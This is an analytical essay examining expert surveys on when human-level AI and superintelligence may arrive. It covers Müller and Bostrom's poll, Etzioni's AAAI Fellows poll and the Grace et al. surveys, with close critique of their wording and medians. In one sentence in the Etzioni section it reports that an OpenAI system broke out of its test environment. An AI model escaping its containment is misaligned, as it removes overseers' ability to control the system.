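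The "never" answers are hard to reconcile with answers to the first question on the form, which asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. "No method will ever contribute to this aim" got 17.8%, or about 30 people. Yet only seven thought that HLMI would never have a 50% chance of existing, so most of the 30 seem to have given a date for HLMI while also saying that no method would contribute to it. Some may have meant that no single method would be enough, and others may have ticked the box in protest. The mismatch is a reason not to assume that everyone read the questions closely.

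### Did the experts expect superintelligence within 30 years?

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts expect that "systems will move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years" after HLMI. This fairly summarizes the whole sample's median of 75%, which is well above even odds. It fits the AGI group best, but also holds for the PT-AI participants and, narrowly, for the Greek researchers.

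Fewer than half of the most cited authors thought superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive within 30 years. Their median answer was exactly 50%. With 29 respondents, the median is the 15th answer when they are sorted, so at most 14 can have answered more than 50%. Some of those who answered 50% may have had no idea.

This matters because Müller and Bostrom had presented the most cited authors as the people whose opinion counted. Their abstract mentions "the best experts", and their invitation to this group said the aim was to find out what "the top 100 cited people" thought. The abstract's date range for HLMI, 2040 to 2050, covers all four groups. A similar range for the probability of superintelligence within 30 years would have been 50% to 90%.

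Müller and Bostrom made an even stronger claim in the abstract of a shorter version, published in 2014, where they reported "an agreement among experts" that AI would probably reach overall human ability around 2040 to 2050 and move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years. But a standard deviation of 35 points indicates little agreement. "Overall human ability" also implies more than the ability to do most jobs as well as a typical human.

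Both abstracts also give a chance of about one in three that "this development" turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity, immediately after a sentence about superintelligence. But the question was about the long-run impact of HLMI and didn't mention anything more capable. Respondents may have included superintelligence in "the long run", or they may have been thinking of unemployment. The one-in-three figure also combines groups whose answers differed widely. The mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 36% in the AGI group and 35% in the PT-AI group, but 21% among the most cited authors and 19% among the Greek researchers.

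Bostrom drew a weaker conclusion in his book, where he prints the most cited authors' 5% and 50% next to the results for the whole sample. He suggests only that HLMI "might perhaps fairly soon thereafter result in superintelligence", and warns against reading much into such surveys. His own forecast differed from the medians in two ways. He thought a 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist by 2075, or even 2100, was too low, even assuming that nothing disrupted science. He also thought superintelligence was more likely to follow soon after HLMI than the respondents did.

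### Dreyfus and the people who didn't reply

The surveyors knew that people who considered HLMI unlikely or confused might not bother to answer, so their invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided and thought that just formulating the questions was biased and a waste of time.

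Dreyfus's objection is unfair as a complaint about the HLMI question, which doesn't imply that HLMI is imminent and would have let him tick "never" three times. It works better against the superintelligence question, which required respondents to assume that HLMI exists and offered only two periods, 2 and 30 years. Dreyfus could have entered 0% for both and explained why in the comments box, but comments didn't affect the median, and his numbers would have been the same as those of an enthusiast who expected HLMI by 2030 and slow progress afterwards.

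To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Two highly cited authors and one PT-AI participant did. The two highly cited authors expected HLMI much sooner than their group did, giving it a 50% chance by about 2025 on average. The PT-AI participant's date for a 50% chance was decades later than the group's median but slightly earlier than its mean, which a few very distant dates had raised.

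The surveyors admitted that three replies were too few to judge confidently, but wrote that they had found no support for the concern that non-respondents expected HLMI later. They hadn't, but 25 of the 28 people had ignored a personal plea as well as the original invitation, and those who shared Dreyfus's opinion would be the least likely to reply. The comparison also covers only the dates for HLMI, so it provides no evidence about how the non-respondents would have answered the superintelligence question.

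### How the wording changed in retelling

Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" in the survey but used it when he described the results. In his book, the H in HLMI stands for "human". In the TED talk, according to the transcript on Amara, he explained the definition as the ability to do "almost any job at least as well as an adult human", which he called "real human-level". The survey's definition required only most jobs, so a machine that could do two-thirds of all jobs would meet it but fall well short of the definition in the talk.

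Others confused HLMI with superintelligence. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, a Future of Life Institute post about the talk, Haas (2015) wrote that Bostrom's polls pointed to artificial *super*intelligence by 2040 or 2050. Those are the median dates for HLMI, so Haas had left out the lag between HLMI and superintelligence. Bostrom had made this mistake easy. When asked in an Oxford Martin School interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, how long we have before a machine becomes superintelligent, he answered "Nobody knows", then cited the survey's median date for human-level AI.

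*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) has a different slip in a footnote, which defines superintelligence as an HLMI that recursively improves itself and cites Bostrom's book. This definition would fit Kruel's question, but neither the book's definition nor Müller and Bostrom's question requires self-improvement, so a superintelligence that human engineers built would count too.

Readers who look up the most cited authors' results can find the wrong ones. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* quotes the superintelligence question in full and calls the survey probably the best available at the time. But it lists this group's dates for HLMI as 2022, 2040 and 2075, and so does AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*. Those dates are for the whole sample, and the correct ones for this group are 2024, 2050 and 2070. The error puts a 50% chance of HLMI ten years too early for the group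 that many readers trust most.

Readers can also easily confuse a probability with a share of respondents. *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity*, a LessWrong discussion, concerns a magazine review of Bostrom's book. The reviewer wrote that about 10% of AI researchers expected human-level AI within ten years. One commenter thought this garbled the finding that half of the researchers gave it at least a 10% chance by 2022. Another checked the paper's graph and saw that about a tenth of the respondents did give it a 50% chance by 2020 or so, which made the reviewer's figure roughly right, though perhaps by accident.

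The individual answers would settle some of these questions, such as how many of the most cited authors chose exactly 50%. The surveyors wrote that they had put the anonymous data and the comments online, but in November 2026 the results page on the PT-AI conference site had only a reference to the paper. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025, so anyone who sees only that date could mistake answers from 2012 and 2013 for a new survey.

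## Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI Fellows and the dispute over what it showed

Bostrom cited his survey with Müller in *Superintelligence*. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the survey gave a false picture of what leading AI researchers believed. In March 2016 he put one question to Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had answered the poll, replied in the same magazine with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence".

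### One question and four boxes

The AAAI names people as Fellows for "significant, sustained contributions" to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts, the AAAI sent Etzioni's anonymous survey to 193 Fellows, and 80 (41%) replied. Müller and Bostrom's survey was answered by 29 of the most cited authors, so Etzioni heard from nearly three times as many senior researchers.

Etzioni's question began "In his book, Nick Bostrom has defined Superintelligence as" an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted social skills and general wisdom among those fields as well as scientific creativity. He then asked the Fellows, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

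That wording comes from Bostrom's 1998 essay, whereas Müller and Bostrom quote the definition in his book. As worded, Etzioni's version is stricter, because the machine must far outdo the best diplomats and therapists as well as the best physicists. A Fellow who expected machines to do better research than any scientist by 2035, but to remain tactless and bad at judging people, would truthfully have answered "in more than 25 years" or "never". Yet such machines could design better AI, which is all that the feedback loop in Good's argument requires.

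Müller and Bostrom had tried to keep their terms neutral, but Etzioni used the word "Superintelligence" and named Bostrom, whose evidence he was disputing. *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*, a BioEdge news item about the poll, quotes a Fellow who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger". The results can't show whether such feelings changed anyone's answer, but a Fellow who wanted to dissociate himself from Bostrom could easily do so by choosing "never".

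These were the answers, with the number of people and the dates that each one implies:

| Answer | Share | Fellows | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the next 10 years" | 0% | 0 | up to March 2026 |
| "In the next 10-25 years" | 7.5% | 6 | March 2026 to March 2041 |
| "In more than 25 years" | 67.5% | 54 | after March 2041 |
| "Never" | 25% | 20 | |

The Fellows almost certainly chose from four options, although AI Impacts isn't certain of this, since Etzioni might have grouped their answers afterwards. Russell reported that he had answered "more than 25 years", and BioEdge quotes another Fellow's comment, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." The comment suggests that this Fellow had to pick from fixed options and found none that fit. The results count this Fellow the same as one who expected superintelligence in 2042.

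The answer options also didn't record how sure people were. A Fellow who saw a 45% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who saw a 1% chance could both sensibly choose "more than 25 years", because both thought a later date or none more likely. Suppose the six Fellows who gave an earlier date put the chance at 60% and the 20 who answered "never" put it at zero. If the 54 who chose "more than 25 years" all put it at 45%, the average among the 80 would be about 35%. If they all put it at 1%, the average would be about 5%. The percentages Etzioni published would be the same in both cases, although most people would find the first much more worrying.

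Even a "never" answer is hard to interpret, because a respondent could choose it while thinking superintelligence more likely than not to arrive. Someone might see a 25% chance within 25 years, a 35% chance later than that, and a 40% chance that it will never happen. "Never" is the likeliest of those three outcomes, but the total chance of arrival is 60%. Etzioni didn't tell respondents how to choose one answer when their probabilities were split like this, and he offered no "don't know" option. Respondents who didn't know probably chose "more than 25 years", the option that committed them to least.

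### From a date to a threat

Etzioni first objected to Bostrom's choice of experts. He subtitled his article as the opinion of "the people who should really know", implying that earlier surveys had asked other people. His objection was fair for Müller and Bostrom's pooled figures, since so many of the replies came from AGI conferences. But Bostrom had also reported the most cited authors' answers about superintelligence separately in his book.

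The Fellows are a good group to ask because people who have worked on AI for decades know how hard the problems are. But they have biases, and may expect AI to progress over the next 25 years at the pace of the last 25.

Etzioni's main argument drew a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. He added the 67.5% who answered "more than 25 years" to the 25% who answered "never", and wrote that for these 92.5% superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The headline turned this into a claim that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat. Editors often write headlines, so the wording may not have been his. By November 2019, when AI Impacts consulted the article, it had the softer title "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which still made a claim about threat.

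Etzioni did not always treat 25 years as beyond the horizon. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, an article for the news site Inverse, lists predictions that Etzioni was comfortable making, including that in 25 years "driving will be a hobby". He could reply that cars are easier to predict than minds. But if nobody can see past 25 years, "centuries" and "never" are guesses too, and the experts don't know when superintelligence will come, which could be soon after the 25 years end.

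Concluding that superintelligence is no threat because it is distant also requires a premise that Etzioni himself didn't hold. He told Carmichael that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a time frame of 50 or 100 years and more, though he objected to treating it as urgent. The 54 Fellows who chose the open-ended option could have had that time frame in mind, or a shorter or much longer one. If he had offered separate options for 25 to 50 years, 50 to 100 years and more than 100 years, he would have learned how many of them expected superintelligence within the time frame he thought reasonable to worry about. Carmichael wrote that many would have chosen "several centuries from now" if they could, but gave no count.

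People who worry about AI have also said that they don't expect human-level AI soon. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published more than a year before the poll, took the risk seriously but predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most researchers expected.

Journalists mostly repeated Etzioni's conclusion. BioEdge summed up what experts thought of malign superintelligence as "Not much". *Picked up from the podium*, in the trade magazine KMWorld, called the poll "a comforting result" and gave the question as "When will AI (superintelligence) arrive?" That paraphrase omits the definition of superintelligence, which included the requirement that made late answers likely. *The fearless side of the great debate* (2017), a web page on AI ethics, cited Etzioni's article as evidence that most mainstream AI researchers think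 doomsday concerns are unfounded, although the Fellows had answered a question about when a very demanding milestone would arrive, not whether to fear it.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Dafoe and Russell began with Bostrom's argument in his book that superintelligence could be disastrous and that people should start work on the problem well in advance. Bostrom writes that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is close, so a poll about dates can't refute it. This is correct about the danger, but dates do affect how much people should do now. If superintelligence is three centuries away, today's researchers can reasonably leave most of the work to later researchers.

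They also argued that the risk, like climate change, should not be ignored just because the worst harm is more than 25 years away. The comparison is imperfect because emissions today cause warming later, so delay does damage, whereas safety work on a machine of unknown design might be wasted. Etzioni made a similar case some years later in the same magazine, arguing that there would be warning signs, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, and that people would then have ample time to design off switches. Whether they would have time depends on how quickly superintelligence follows the first signs. Müller and Bostrom had asked experts something close to this in their lag question, but Etzioni had not.

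The reply's most damaging point was that Etzioni had not asked the Fellows about a threat at all. Müller and Bostrom had asked about good and bad outcomes, and Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the most cited authors who responded gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". But they read slightly too much into this result. The question was about the long-run effect of human-level AI, and an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe. Neither survey asked whether *superintelligent* AI is a threat to humanity, so neither could establish Etzioni's headline or its opposite.

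Russell's own answer shows that a Fellow could tick "more than 25 years" and still be worried. He had ticked it himself, and he wrote that Etzioni had "completely misconstrued" his response. Bostrom would probably have ticked it too, since he thought the experts in his own survey had put too little weight on late dates. Because the poll was anonymous, Etzioni had no way of knowing which answer was Russell's, or of telling worried Fellows from unworried ones who ticked the same box. Russell was already well known for his concern and may have been unusual, so his answer doesn't show that many of the other 53 Fellows who ticked the box agreed with him.

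Dafoe and Russell also argued that the results were "entirely consistent" with Müller and Bostrom's. More than half of the earlier respondents had put even a 50% chance of *human-level* AI more than 25 years away, so it was predictable that most Fellows would put superintelligence beyond 25 years. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reported in a notice that Dafoe and Russell had found the surveys' results similar in a longer analysis. It also called Dafoe a research associate of the institute, which the magazine's note about him left out. That affiliation gave him a stake in the dispute, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

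The claim that the two surveys are consistent is correct, but consistency is a weak test here because an open-ended answer option fits any late forecast. The Fellows' answers would have been equally consistent with a survey median of 2045 or 2400. The 20 Fellows who answered "never" have no counterpart in the earlier survey, because Müller and Bostrom did not ask whether superintelligence would ever arrive.

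### Did 75% think superintelligence inevitable?

Dafoe and Russell suggested another headline for the same results, "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They counted everyone who had not answered "never", adding the 67.5% to the 7.5% who expected superintelligence within 10 to 25 years.

"Inevitable" is too strong for what those people said. The question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, so a Fellow who thought it 60% likely to happen one day had to name a period or deny that it would ever happen. Most people in that position would name a period. The Fellow who wrote "Centuries most likely. But not never" rejected a confident denial but did not claim that nothing could stop superintelligence. Others may have expected it only if no war or ban intervened. A researcher can also think that people will build superintelligence while believing that they could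 decide not to.

A defensible headline would have been that 75% of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence at some point, most of them in more than 25 years. Even that assumes each Fellow chose the answer they thought more likely than not, which Etzioni didn't ask them to do. Dafoe and Russell seem to have meant their version as a parody, to show that the same four numbers could support an alarming headline as easily as a reassuring one. It works as a parody, but anyone who quotes the 75% as a finding is making the mistake they were mocking.

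Finally, they pointed out that on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example should make people hesitate to trust the 20 Fellows who said "never", but it proves little about AI, because nobody keeps a record of the times an eminent scientist correctly called something impossible. It is also awkward for anyone defending a survey of the most cited researchers, since Rutherford would have been near the top of any such list in physics.

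### What Etzioni said afterwards

Etzioni's response, dated November 2, 2016, was short and friendly. He apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Bostrom accepted the apology. He wrote that he and his critics agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work and that scientists should judge statements about the risk of AI by data. He added that his article had "offered unique data on this topic". But his data were about timing, not risk, so he had repeated the inference that Dafoe and Russell objected to. He did not mention Russell's answer or the missing question about threat. On the remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell".

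Etzioni's own forecast was later than anything his respondents could express. In a podcast that year with GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, he called the existential risk "way overblown" and thought it "hundreds of years" off. He considered an asteroid much more likely to end life as we know it than AI was to turn evil. His poll gave the Fellows no way to make such a judgment about probability. In October he told Scientific American, for its article *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, that AI had a long way to go before anyone should worry about handing the world over to machines. According to GeekWire, he was still telling audiences after the exchange with Dafoe and Russell that the Go program AlphaGo was "nothing more than a fancy calculator" and that his six-year-old son had more autonomy than any AI system, though he did think people should worry about jobs.

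Etzioni later became warier of long forecasts. In February 2023, according to Buteau's collection of quotations, *Lessons from Oren Etzioni*, he said that "prognosticating beyond 20 years" is for philosophers and writers. This fits his claim that 25 years is past the horizon, but not a forecast of "hundreds of years".

By 2026 Etzioni was writing mostly about existing AI. Buteau quotes an August column on how AI systems go wrong in which he wrote, "None of this requires superintelligence." He was discussing failures of containment, not human extinction, but the remark also applies to the 2016 headline. A machine can do serious harm long before it has better social skills than the best human brains, so we can infer little about when AI becomes dangerous from a late date for superintelligence. In October, Etzioni (2026) used *Etzioni on AI* to describe a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark,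 one of the best-known people warning about AI. They disagreed about whether an OpenAI system that had broken out of its test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or of human error. Both thought that AI companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

### The first box closes

The poll's "next 10 years" ended in March 2026, and superintelligence as the poll defined it had not arrived. Early that year, in GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes and the messy reality of the AI boom*, Etzioni described AI agents that saved him an hour and a half on one request and produced garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said. Such a system could be brilliant in many fields and still not meet the poll's definition, which required it to be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

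All 80 Fellows were right not to choose the first option, superintelligence within ten years. This gives almost no reason to believe one group over another, because the six who expected it by 2041, the 54 who expected it later and the 20 who ruled it out all made the same prediction about those ten years. It also doesn't show that they were right to be confident, because a Fellow who thought in 2016 that the chance by 2026 was 20% would have avoided the first option, as would one who thought it was one in a million.

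The second answer option is a useful test because the Fellows disagreed about it. It covers the period up to March 2041, and only six people chose it. Croxton (2026) reported that November, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. If it does, those six will have been right and the other 74 wrong. However, it may not be simple to decide whether it has arrived. A machine that outdid every living scientist but gave poor advice to a grieving friend would still fail Etzioni's chosen definition, as the Fellows who answered "never" could fairly insist.

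## The three questions of Grace and colleagues, 2016 to 2023

Allan Dafoe had already helped run a larger survey when he criticized Etzioni's poll in November 2016. That May and June, he and four colleagues, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. They reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions.

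| Wave | People contacted | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2016 | 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences | 352 (21%) |
| June to August 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences | 738 (17%) |
| October 2023 | Authors from five conferences and a journal in 2022, at 18,459 working email addresses | 2,778 (15%) |

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the first wave, ran a follow-up with others in 2019. They changed many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes much of their data as not directly comparable.

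### A broader sample

Most people these surveys reached had not chosen to attend a conference on general AI. The 2023 invitation described its topic only as "the future of AI progress", whereas Müller and Bostrom's had mentioned a forthcoming book called *Superintelligence*. The 2023 invitation also offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, which should attract people without strong views. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

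The respondents were also newer to AI than Etzioni's Fellows, with a median career length of six years in 2016. They had seen fewer periods of optimism about AI, but they probably knew the current methods better than many Fellows did. Seniority seems not to have mattered much within the sample, since neither citations nor years in the field predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI.

Researchers in industry are underrepresented. In 2023 they were 61% as common among respondents as among people who didn't reply. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. If that holds generally, a sample with more people from industry would have given somewhat higher probabilities of explosive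 progress.

To keep the survey short, Grace's team gave each person a random subset of the questions. Three questions concerned an intelligence explosion, and in 2023 each respondent got at most one of these. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 282 answers to the question about superintelligence, 298 to one about a speed-up in technology and 299 to one about an argument. About two-thirds of the 2,778 respondents therefore answered none of the three.

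AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that a random subset is still an unbiased sample of everyone who took the survey, and 282 replies is more than the 170 Müller and Bostrom received. But writing that 2,778 researchers gave superintelligence a 60% chance overstates the number who answered the question by a factor of about ten.

AI Impacts reports the 2016 and 2022 medians for these three questions but not the number of replies. The number may have been small in 2016, since five questions about the causes of AI progress in that year's survey got only 59 to 71 replies each.

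### A stricter human level

All three waves defined HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues adapted Müller and Bostrom's definition and made it more demanding, partly because they feared it had encouraged interpretations that set the bar too low. They also wanted to capture what people usually mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI".

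| | Müller and Bostrom | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: breadth | "most human professions" | "every task" |
| HLMI: level | "at least as well as a typical human" | "better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| Superintelligence: breadth | "most professions" | "all professions" |
| Superintelligence: level | "greatly surpasses the performance of every human" | "vastly better than humans", in ability or in cost |

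Under the new definition, the natural comparison for a machine that drafts merger agreements is with lawyers, because other people don't do that task for a living. This removes the question of whether a machine that drafts them badly is as good as a typical human. The definition also adds a test of cost, so a robot surgeon that outperformed every hospital but cost ten million dollars per operation would not qualify.

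Respondents also had to ignore aspects of a task for which "being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as "being accepted as a jury member". That was the only example, and other cases are less clear. Parents may want a human nanny because they trust people more, or because human nannies are better with children. The first reason looks like the jury case, but the second is a shortcoming of the machine. A respondent's forecast for HLMI could shift by decades depending on which reason they decided applied to care work, therapy or teaching.

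The phrase "every task" also changes what the lag question measures. Suppose machines overtake lawyers in 2040 but don't overtake plumbers, the last profession left, until 2070. HLMI then arrives in 2070, when machines may already be vastly better than any lawyer. Because superintelligence requires "all professions", the lag runs from 2070 until machines are vastly better than plumbers too. In Müller and Bostrom's version, a respondent could ignore plumbing altogether.

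### Vastly better, or vastly cheaper

The survey's superintelligence question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked how likely "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions" was within two years of that point, and within thirty. A note in brackets explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

The "or" means that a system can qualify on cost alone. Suppose that on the day HLMI arrives, a program drafts contracts slightly better than a good lawyer for slightly less money. The program never improves, but the cost of running it halves every three years. After thirty years it is vastly cheaper, at about a thousandth of its original cost, but still only slightly better than a good lawyer. If the same happened in every profession, the world would have superintelligence as the survey defined it, even though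 no machine was much smarter than a person.

No such machine would meet either of Bostrom's definitions or Good's. The question does not use the word "superintelligence", but AI Impacts published the answers under the heading "Probability of superintelligence".

The gloss clarifies a point that Müller and Bostrom's question had left unclear: in jobs with a natural ceiling on performance, such as proofreading, a machine can far surpass people by doing the work much more cheaply. But the gloss also lets lower cost count in physics and medicine, where ability could go much further.

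If respondents had taken the gloss literally, many should have given high probabilities for thirty years after HLMI, because computing has been getting cheaper for decades and they had no reason to expect that to stop at HLMI. Robots are an obstacle, since "all professions" includes those that need robots, and motors and steel don't get cheaper as quickly as computing. But it seems at least as likely that many respondents read "vastly better", pictured an extremely clever machine and mostly ignored the gloss in brackets.

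The question is also loose about which humans the machines must outperform. Müller and Bostrom specified "every human", while this question uses only "humans", so a machine vastly better than the average surgeon but roughly level with the best one might count. The question also doesn't require one system to do everything, whereas Bostrom's definitions describe a single intellect. The definition of HLMI refers to "machines" in the plural, and "machine intelligence" could cover thousands of specialized programs, each superb at one profession and useless at the rest.

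### A tenfold speed-up

The speed-up question also assumed HLMI and used the same two periods. It asked how likely it was that the rate of "global technological improvement" would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of machine intelligence.

Here the brackets contain "e.g.", not "i.e.", so ten is only an example, and a respondent who considered a fivefold increase dramatic could count it. There is also no agreed unit of technological improvement. One person might think of new drugs approved each year, another of computer chip speed and a third of economic growth, and a large supply of cheap machine researchers might affect these very differently. Drug approvals, for instance, depend on clinical trials, which take time however capable the researchers are.

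The starting rate is also unclear. By the time machines can do every task, they will probably have been doing most research tasks for years. If technology is already improving five times as fast as today when HLMI arrives, a respondent has to decide whether a tenfold increase means ten times today's rate or fifty times. Someone who firmly expected acceleration, but expected most of it before HLMI, might give a low answer for the two years after it.

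Finally, HLMI requires only that machines *could* do every task, since respondents had to "think feasibility, not adoption". Technological progress will speed up only if people use the machines. A respondent could be sure that HLMI could speed up progress tenfold and still doubt that governments would allow it.

### An argument about research

The third question is different in kind. It began "Some people have argued the following", and then gave a two-step argument:

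1. If AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself.
2. In less than five years, the resulting feedback "could" make technology advance more than ten times as fast.

Respondents then chose one of five answers to "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?", from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)".

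This argument is Good's feedback loop with a five-year limit, but the answers are not probabilities that an intelligence explosion will happen. Because the argument starts with "if", a researcher who was certain that AI would never do nearly all research could still think it correct. The conclusion says "could", so the speed-up only has to be possible. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that automated research would lead to a tenfold speed-up within five years. If she judges the argument as written, she might well choose "quite likely", because a 30% chance is enough for "could". If she reads "could" as "would", she should choose "unlikely", which is three options lower.

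The phrase "broadly correct" also makes the answers harder to interpret. The argument's first step is close to a truism, and most of the disagreement is about the second. A respondent who accepted the feedback loop but expected it to take fifteen years might call the argument broadly correct because they agree with the mechanism, or incorrect because they disagree with the deadline.

The argument also differs from the other two questions in starting when AI does nearly all research. That could happen well before HLMI, since a machine could design better AI without being able to wire houses or comfort patients. It could also happen well after HLMI, or never, if machines could do every task but laboratories kept employing human researchers.

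### The answers

These are the medians from all three waves:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Argument broadly correct | about even | about even | about even |

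Only the chance of superintelligence within thirty years changed, rising from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022. This may mean very little, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. A median can therefore jump ten points when a few respondents move from one round number to the next. For example, if 48% of a group answer 60% or more, the median might be 50%, but if 52% do, it is at least 60%.

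The 2016 answers also varied widely around the medians. The middle half ran from 1% to 25% for superintelligence within two years, and from 5% to 50% for a speed-up within two years.

Answers to the argument question were spread across all five boxes:

| Argument broadly correct? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
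| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

In 2016 the median answer was barely "about even". In the 2017 paper's figures, exactly half of the respondents chose one of the two lowest answers. AI Impacts later gave slightly different figures for 2016, with 49% choosing those answers, which puts the median in the middle one. "About even" also describes the typical researcher poorly, because only a fifth to a quarter of respondents chose it. In 2023 nearly as many chose "quite unlikely".

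### Why a speed-up seemed likelier than superintelligence

In every wave, respondents thought a dramatic speed-up in technology was more likely than machines becoming vastly better at all professions. Different people answered the two questions in 2023, but each group had nearly 300 respondents, so chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap.

The breadth of the questions explains some of the difference. To speed up technology, machines have to be good at research and plentiful. They don't have to be vastly better than people at hairdressing, or even at research if there are enough of them. The "e.g." also contributes, because it let respondents count a smaller increase, while "all professions" gave them no similar leeway.

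Over thirty years, though, the two probabilities ought to be closer together. If technology becomes ten times faster two years after HLMI, the remaining 28 years bring as much progress as 280 years at the old rate. We would expect machines that were already better and cheaper than people at everything to be *vastly* better or cheaper by then. A respondent could still give probabilities that are further apart if they expected the speed-up to come late in the period. If it came after 25 years, the last five would bring only 50 years' worth of progress. Otherwise, they would have to think that centuries' worth of progress could leave machines not vastly better or cheaper than people in some professions.

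That is easier to believe if "vastly better" refers only to ability. It is hard to say what a vastly better kindergarten teacher would do that an excellent one doesn't, but easy to imagine one that costs a hundredth as much. So the gap between 60% and 80% is another hint that many respondents overlooked the note about cost.

Respondents gave low two-year probabilities on both questions, which may be because they pictured HLMI as a world in which people still had to do AI research, and so left out the feedback loop. HLMI covers every task, including those of an AI researcher, so machines should be able to replace AI researchers by the time it arrives at the latest. But when AI Impacts asked some of the 2016 respondents about particular jobs, their median for an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher was 50 years, while others gave HLMI an even chance in 40. Because different people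 answered the two questions, this can't show that any one person held inconsistent views, but the groups were random and shouldn't differ much on average.

### Why the lags stayed put when HLMI came closer

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents as a whole gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace and colleagues found the change statistically significant in the half of the sample where they tested it. Adding four venues didn't cause the change, since respondents from the old and new venues gave almost the same date. Over the same period, none of the medians for the lag questions changed. The share of respondents who thought the intelligence-explosion argument likely or quite likely fell from 33% to 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

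This is consistent, because the lag questions assume that HLMI already exists. Many researchers learned from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 that machines could do things they had expected to take longer, but they learned much less from it about what would happen after HLMI.

Still, a researcher who thought AI was improving *faster* than expected should have changed both answers. Suppose that in 2022 she expected HLMI in 38 years and superintelligence 30 years after that. A year later, she decides that AI is advancing 50% faster than she had thought. She now expects HLMI in about 25 years, close to the survey's new date, and superintelligence 20 years after that, so her probability of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI should rise noticeably.

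Another researcher might see ChatGPT as a lucky advance that bypassed some hard problems without changing the speed of work on the rest. He would predict HLMI sooner but leave his estimate of the lag unchanged. The 2023 medians fit his view better than the first researcher's. They also fit a more mundane explanation, that people who have never thought much about the period after HLMI write 10% to mean "unlikely but possible" in any year. Only a survey that asked the same people both questions in both years, along with their reasons, could distinguish between these explanations.

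### What the published summaries changed

The papers on these surveys paraphrase the questions, and the paraphrases differ from what respondents read. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 waves, appeared as a journal article in October 2025.

| | Questionnaire | 2017 paper | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | "all professions", by ability or cost | "vastly better than humans in all tasks" | all professions in the text, "all tasks" in a figure caption |
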